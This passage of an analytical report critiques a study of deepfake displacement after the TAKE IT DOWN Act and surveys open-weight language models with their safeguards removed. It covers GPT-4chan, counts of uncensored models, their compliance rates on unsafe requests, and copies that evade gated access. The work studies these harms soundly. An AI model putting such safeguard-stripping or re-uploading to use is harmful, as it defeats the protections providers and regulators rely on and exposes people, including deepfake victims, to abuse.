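"New contributors" include people returning after two months without posting. 4chan's users are anonymous, so the researchers could not count contributors there.

Over 23 weeks, the extra posts amount to about 23% of all posts in Website A's deepfake section during the study, 15% on the 4chan board, and 5% under Website B's AI-generated tag. The 4chan increase is the largest in number of posts but has the weakest statistical support. With only ten sections to rank, an unaffected section would come first by chance one time in ten, so the p-value could not have been lower than 0.1. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark the result as significant because it reached that minimum.

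They also read the text of 1,000 posts that started threads on the 4chan board, and classified 86.1% as requests for deepfakes or similar fakes. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. This makes MrDeepfakes a less likely source of the increase, because that site officially allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, and a man who wanted fake nudes of a coworker had much less reason to use it.

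### Did the closure cause the increases?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites instead of reducing it. The increases are fairly convincing, but the explanation is much less so, mostly because AI tools were improving and spreading at the same time. The deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted were already widely available before the vote. Better tools make deepfakes easier to produce but do little for a section devoted to something like vintage pornography. Deepfake sections would therefore have grown more than predicted even if Congress had done nothing and MrDeepfakes had stayed open. Repeating the analysis on other sections cannot rule this out, because better tools would not have increased activity there in the same way.

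The results for Website B fit this explanation fairly well. The site uses "Fakes" for images altered to look like someone else and "AI-generated" for anything made with AI tools, which can include pictures of people who do not exist. If MrDeepfakes users had arrived in large numbers, posts tagged "Fakes" or "Celebrities" should have increased. Instead, "Fakes" stayed close to the prediction and "Celebrities" fell below it, though not significantly. The researchers acknowledge that users may have avoided those two tags because of the law. In that case, some of the rise in "AI-generated" could come from posts that would previously have been tagged "Fakes" or "Celebrities".

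A better comparison would be AI-generated pornography of invented people on the same site. It would benefit from the same improvements in tools, but the law does not target it and MrDeepfakes did not specialize in it. If deepfakes of real people increased more than AI-generated pornography of invented people, that would be much stronger evidence of displacement.

The timing at Website A is a problem because posting began to rise above the prediction in mid-March and was clearly above it by mid-April, before either event. Users could have heard about the bill and moved early to a site that ignores removal requests, but they could hardly have foreseen that MrDeepfakes would lose its service provider. British regulators had also given websites until March 16 to assess their risk of hosting illegal content.

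The researchers reran the analysis with March 16 as the starting date. The average gap was similar, at 763 posts and 103 new contributors a week, and the ratio for posts rose from 79 to 635. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the ratio should rise once the weeks when the gap was opening no longer count as "before". The test supports a break in March but does not connect it to the American law. The closure of MrDeepfakes may have added to the increase at Website A but cannot have started it.

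4chan has a different timing problem, because an incident took the whole site offline from April 14 until April 25, three days before the House vote. The comparison with other boards removes the effect of the outage only if all the boards recovered at the same pace. People who had waited eleven days to request an image may have returned faster than people who browse anime pictures, although this would not easily explain an increase that lasted for months.

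Even if the vote and the closure together caused the increases, the study cannot separate their effects. Suppose the law scared some of Website A's users into posting 300 fewer times a week, while the closure of MrDeepfakes brought in 1,037 extra posts. Posts would rise by the observed 737, and the law would appear to have contributed to the increase even though it reduced posting. Alternatively, the law alone might have pushed people toward sites that ignore removal requests. Both would count as displacement, but the first would be a reason to keep the law and worry about closures, while the second would be a reason to worry about the law. Civitai's ban in the same month could also have moved people.

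The law may also have affected the comparison sections, because it covers real intimate images as well as fake ones. Website B's comparison sections include voyeur and upskirt photographs, which are often taken without consent. If some people stopped posting these, the predictions would be too low and the deepfake sections would seem to have grown more than they did. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro assume that the law mainly affected the deepfake sections.

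### The missing total

The study leaves out the change at MrDeepfakes itself, where new posts stopped completely. To estimate displacement, researchers would need to subtract that loss from the gains elsewhere. The figures from Han and colleagues allow a rough comparison. By November 2023, MrDeepfakes had accumulated 42,986 videos and 43,350 forum posts in about 300 weeks, so its average was

(42,986 + 43,350) / 300 ≈ 288 a week

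The three other sites gained about 4,134 posts a week, or 14 times MrDeepfakes' average. MrDeepfakes had been growing, but even five times its average would account for only about a third of the increase. So most of the increase can't have come from people moving their posts from MrDeepfakes to the other sites. Either many people who had only watched videos on MrDeepfakes began making requests, or most of the growth had another cause.

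The three sites might therefore have gained more posts than MrDeepfakes lost, as the researchers suggest when they describe net growth. But posts are a poor measure for this comparison, because the median MrDeepfakes video had 14,300 views, whereas a 4chan post might be a one-line reply that disappears within days. The closure could have greatly reduced how many people saw a particular actress's face in a pornographic video, even as posts about other women increased. The researchers counted neither views nor activity on other sites and private channels.

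The study does show that posting at three large sites did not collapse in the five months after the vote. A strong deterrent would probably have shown up in these data, but a weak one that only slowed the growth in posting could easily be missed.

### After the removal duties took effect

The study ended before the law required platforms to remove images, so its 2025 data can show how people reacted to the prospect of removals, but not whether removals work. The criminal provisions took effect when Trump signed the Act, but platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a removal process. According to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, platforms must now remove an intimate image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Another FTC notice (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation.

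Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report no evidence of removals at any of the three sites, but their appendix qualifies this. Website B seems to honor removal requests and lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it has agreed not to host. 4chan explains how to submit a request, but its posts usually vanish before anyone could act on one. Website A has no removal process, and its technical records point to Belize. According to an FTC letter, the law covers platforms that regularly publish such images. That probably includes Website A, but a fine would be hard to collect.

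Enforcement has begun with warnings. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an advocacy group that campaigned for the Act, reports in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* that the FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit and Discord. The agency also warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC did not name these 12 publicly, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). It objected that they had no process for requesting removal. A company could meet that objection by adding a form while still producing the images, and a woman can use the form only if she knows an image of her exists.

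On June 12, 2026, the US government announced that it had seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which published fake nudes of famous women (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). Italian police had alerted US authorities, who then shared evidence with France, and the Department of Justice says this led to an arrest in Nice. TechSpot notes that the department referred to thousands of forgeries on the sites, while federal prosecutors in New Jersey referred to hundreds of thousands of images and videos. The arrest may matter more than the seizures, because seizing a domain takes away a site's address but not its files. Vu and colleagues reached a similar view about Kiwi Farms.

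Individuals have faced charges too. In April 2026, a 37-year-old man became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries. NCOSE says he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based AI models on his phone, so closing any one of them would hardly have stopped him. The Department of Justice has also announced the arrest of two people accused of creating and distributing AI deepfakes. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) describes a flurry of prosecutions by July and says some of them raise serious questions.

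Nobody can yet say how often platforms comply. The Act does not require them to publish figures, and Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges them to add removal requests to the transparency reports that many already issue. Meta told Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, that it had been complying for several months before the deadline, but that does not show how often it complied. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still asked the public to report platforms that missed the 48-hour limit. The agency does not appear to have sued a platform under these rules so far.

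No published study seems to cover the months since May 2026. A good start would be to extend the data on Website A, which ignores removal requests, and Website B, which seems to honor them. If the removal duty displaces deepfakes, posting should fall at B and rise at A. If posting falls at B and stays level at A, the duty has probably reduced the total across the two sites.

Displacement was much easier here than after most of Reddit's bans. Reddit quickly closed the forums that r/fatpeoplehate's members created as replacements, but deepfake makers could move to the three sites that were already running. Websites A and B each had more contributors than MrDeepfakes had in 2023, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that anyone was removing the posts. The closest parallel is the Parler shutdown, but the Reddit and Parler studies tracked individual people. Because Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro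 tracked sites, they could not tell whether any of the new contributors at Websites A and B had ever used MrDeepfakes.

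## Language models shared with their safeguards removed

When a group posts its modified version of an open-weight language model, people outside the group can use it or build on it without going through any provider.

### A model trained on one forum's posts

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a model called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, where racist abuse is routine. He then let bots running the model post on the same board. They wrote about 15,000 messages in a day, and many users replied without realizing they were talking to software.

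Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face. The company first restricted it, partly by switching off the feature that let visitors try it in a browser, and soon disabled downloads. This couldn't stop Kilcher's bots, because he had his own copy, and other sites still offered the file. But anyone else who wanted the model now had to find a copy elsewhere and have a computer that could run it. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning Kilcher for releasing the bots.

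### Originals and copies

Far more such models exist now. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything from 15 prolific accounts. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the resulting 17,727 candidates into types and discarded 30.3% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards and 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and so run more easily on home computers. No person checked the sorting, so GPT-5's error rate is unknown.

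The originals averaged about 2.4 copies each, but the copying was very uneven. One account's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while the other originals averaged fewer than two. Only about a quarter of the people who made originals also distributed compressed copies, so other people did most of the copying. This is evidence against the prediction that a customized model will be used mainly by the group that wants it, although a copy shows only that somebody expected others to want the model.

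10a Labs concludes that removing an original does not meaningfully reduce a model's availability. This is true of a model with several copies in other accounts, but we can't tell from an average how many models have no such copies. The researchers could have run a better test, because an account that had published 936 of the copies disappeared from Hugging Face after they collected their data. They report that downstream copies remain, but not how many of the 936 models were still available.

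Three accounts made 52% of all the copies, so Hugging Face could quickly remove a large share of them, though other people could compress the originals again. But one of the three had published more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were such copies. Closing that account would remove about 70 other models for each of these copies.

### What "malicious" and "downloaded" mean

10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended a model without safeguards. The researchers classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud, or for content that exploits the lack of safeguards. They called the rest "ambiguous", which would include a program that summarizes someone's own documents.

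Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, reached a much lower figure. Two security professionals read the code and descriptions of 229 such programs and judged 14 (6%) malicious and most benign. The two groups of researchers used different standards and samples, so the share of malicious programs may not have risen, and neither percentage measures how many programs have hurt anyone. All 14 programs were for role-play or storytelling labeled "not safe for work", which Lin and colleagues count as cybercrime. That label covers sexual content but also dark and self-harm themes, and the program they describe in most detail, HitlerGPT, imitates Hitler and produces racist text. Some role-play services have hosted material about child abuse, which is plainly harmful, but many countries allow sexual fiction about adults.

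Most of the programs also seem to have had small audiences. Together they had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. That is an average of seven each, and 109 of the programs had more than a third of the total.

The number of models likewise depends on what researchers count:

| Study | Models | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies | Keywords and prolific accounts, sorted by GPT-5 |
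| Lin and colleagues | 11,598, about three quarters of them compressed | Connections to known models and training data |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 repositories | Keywords, including "roleplay" |

The most downloaded model that Lin and colleagues call uncensored, with more than 19 million downloads, is an ordinary base model that the French company Mistral released without safeguards, so there were none to remove. The third study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), may include role-play models that still refuse dangerous requests.

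The label is usually accurate for the models researchers have tested, though. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models, which complied with 80.0% of them on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models he tested.

Download counts are a poor guide to what people do with a model's answers. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across his collection, while one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, so bots and automated tests inflate the total. A company can also download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users that could have needed only one download.

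The number of new programs, a better measure of demand, rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The increase began before November 2025, when a new automated tool helped raise the supply of original models from about 89 a month to 338. 10a Labs therefore attributes the growth in programs more to Ollama, which distributes models and makes them easy to run at home. The instructions for 43% of the programs mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. This explanation is plausible, but programs that use ordinary models may have multiplied just as quickly, and the researchers did not make that comparison.

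### What descendants inherit

People who modify a model on Hugging Face can list the model they started from, so researchers can draw family trees. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced these trees in a snapshot of 1.86 million models and found lines of descent almost 40 generations long. They also compared the tags that describe each model, such as its license, language and purpose. Related models had more similar tags than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, because people tend to change the same things.

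This resemblance is between descriptions, so it doesn't show whether the models behave alike. Lin and colleagues have more direct evidence. In their tests, compressed copies answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with 72% for the models they came from, so compression preserves nearly all of a model's tendency to answer. Merging two models is less predictable. In one case the original models answered 85% and 47% of the requests, and the merged model answered 58%, somewhat below the midpoint of 66%. Traits can also pass to a model trained on another model's output, but so far this has appeared mainly in laboratory experiments.

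Users of a model's distant descendant may not be able to find out what it inherited. Laufer and colleagues found that a model's documentation is about half as long as its parent's, and that roughly 30% of modified models have documentation that mentions automatic generation. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face name their training data in the site's standard field. Suppose the comedy forum posted a model it had trained on insults, and someone merged it into a writing assistant three generations later. A person who downloaded the assistant might well not know why it was sometimes nasty.

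The 7% of downloads that go to models modified at least twice may understate how common repeated modification is. *Economies of Open Intelligence* bases that figure on 2,875 models that each ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. These models account for about half of all downloads, but the sample leaves out the less popular models that hobbyists make from one another's work. The study also found that three organizations that mostly repackage other people's models had more than 22% of downloads of recent models. Most of this repackaging is presumably harmless, but it shows that people often get models from someone other than the maker.

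### License terms that disappear

A company that releases an open-weight model can use its license to prohibit certain uses even if someone removes the model's safeguards. Google's license for its Gemma models, for example, prohibits sexual chatbots and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same terms. Apache 2.0, a common permissive license, doesn't restrict what people use a model for.

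Such terms often disappear as people modify a model. Laufer and colleagues compared about 320,000 pairs of parent models and models derived from them, and found that the license changed in 15% of pairs, usually becoming more permissive. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026), another study of Hugging Face, found that people replaced a restrictive license with a permissive one in 8% of fine-tuning steps. With adapters, the more common problem was a missing license: 56.7% had none, compared with 4.5% of their parent models.

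*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into the programs that use them. In 35.5% of these moves from model to program, a permissive license replaced a restrictive one. Licenses written specifically for AI models were kept only 0.4% of the time. These figures probably overstate how often people violate licenses, because programmers can put a permissive license on their own code without claiming that it covers the model the code downloads, though they may still have to pass on the model's terms.

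The original license terms still apply after a model is relabeled, but the new label hides them from the next user. To enforce the terms, the company that wrote them has to discover the violation and decide that it's worth pursuing. *Don't Trust the Label* warns rights holders that a restrictive license "is not enforcement".

Enforcement is easiest against businesses. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran models without safeguards, and 25 of them used models whose licenses prohibited commercial use. Most of the sites charged money, and 71% also offered models with safeguards or closed models such as GPT-4o. Payment companies and the providers of closed models could therefore pressure the sites, even though no provider controlled the models without safeguards.

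### Gated access and removal

A developer can also gate a model by requiring people to share their contact details or accept conditions before they download it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that gated models made up more than 3.6% of downloads in 2025. A gate lets the developer record who asked for the model and turn people away. But one approved user can modify the model and upload the result without a gate. Sokhansanj notes that people can use such copies to avoid leaving a record with the original developer.

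Hugging Face can remove those copies, but Lin and colleagues report that it acts only when users complain. They also found that a third of the models without safeguards had spread to five other platforms, so a model removed from Hugging Face is often still available elsewhere. Image models that Civitai banned also remained available because people re-uploaded them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated tool, told NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that he was working to keep the tool available if platforms removed the models people make with it.

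### When EU law treats a modifier as a provider

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too, but only if the change is large enough. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set that threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original.

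A common approximation for the amount of computation in training is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold for modifying it would be 2.4 × 10²³. If the comedy forum trained that model on 100 million tokens of insults, it would use

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

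which is 50,000 times too small. If nobody can work out how much computation the original required, the Commission uses a fallback of about 3.3 × 10²² operations, which is still nearly 7,000 times what the forum would use.

The test therefore exempts almost every group that customizes a model. This makes sense if the aim is to spare small developers from paperwork, but the amount of computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Training a model to answer every request may take the same amount of computation as training it to write better recipes. Even a modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, unless the original is one of the most powerful models, to which the Act applies additional safety duties. Someone who releases a model under a free and open-source license is also exempt from some of the documentation duties.

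Other rules can still apply to how someone uses a model. A business that turns one into a hiring tool, for example, may take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, and laws on fraud or child abuse material cover people who use a model to break them. But these rules give the authorities little reason to act against a person who only uploads a model.

### The case for keeping these models available

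There are good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. A security researcher may need to see how malicious code works to defend against it. A novelist may want a murderer to sound convincing. Ordinary chatbots also sometimes reject harmless requests. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that people can also use such models to catch criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher on terrorism, said law enforcement might use them to simulate attacks.

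Weidmann objects more broadly that a very small number of companies decide what everyone's AI may say. He thinks that keeping unrestricted models from the public while powerful people have them would make existing power permanent. Leibo and colleagues share his worry about a single standard, but they would keep some fundamental safeguards. Gated access could satisfy the security researcher, but a company would still decide who deserves access, which Weidmann opposes.

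He also compares AI to a search engine. If people can already find the same material, a model that provides it should add little harm. As with a ban, the effect has to be measured against what would have happened otherwise, and it can be small. GPT-4chan, for example, mostly added racist posts to a board where people were already writing many. Ordinary models also comply with about a fifth of unsafe requests, and determined users can sometimes get them to comply with more.

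A model without safeguards can increase harm even if the information it gives was already available, because it can also speed up the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to send scam messages and 900 of them could find a script elsewhere. If each person with a script sends 10 messages a day, the model raises the daily total from 9,000 to 10,000. If it also writes replies fast enough for each person to send 50 messages a day, the total becomes 50,000.

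A model can also encourage someone in a way that a page of search results can't. Hunter described models that cheerfully praised a plan to build a bomb, and he worried about the effect on a person with no other social contact. NPR's evidence of actual misuse is anecdotal. It includes a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an uncensored model to research explosives. Nobody can monitor what people ask a model running on their own computers, so the small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

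The comparison with a search engine is least convincing when the material is about a particular person. A teenager can find sexual stories online without a model, but a humiliating one about a classmate doesn't exist until a person or a model writes it.
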